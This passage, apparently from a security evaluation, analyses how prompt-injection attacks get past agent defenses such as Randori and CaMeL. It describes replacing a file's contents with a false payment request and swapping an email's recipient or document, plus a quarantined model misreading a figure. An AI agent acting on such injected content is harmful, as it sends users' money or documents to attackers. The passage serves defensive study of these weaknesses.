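Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The two that succeeded used the same attack on the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had approved this use of the file, so the system allowed the false request. Without that approval, the system would have blocked both the attack and the payment the user wanted. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

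The email example has the same weakness. If the rule accepts any trusted colleague, an attacker could replace Bob's address with another colleague's. The attacker could also change the document's name in the notes, so that Bob receives a different document that he is allowed to read. In either case, the program, labels and permissions would be in order, but the email would have the wrong recipient or the wrong document.

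Accidental errors can get through in the same way. If the quarantined model misreads "fifteen" as "fifty", the label still correctly identifies the source of the number. In the financial chain, a label could have shown that the false figure for Boeing's costs was supposed to come from a company filing, but a source check would still have had to compare the figure with the filing.
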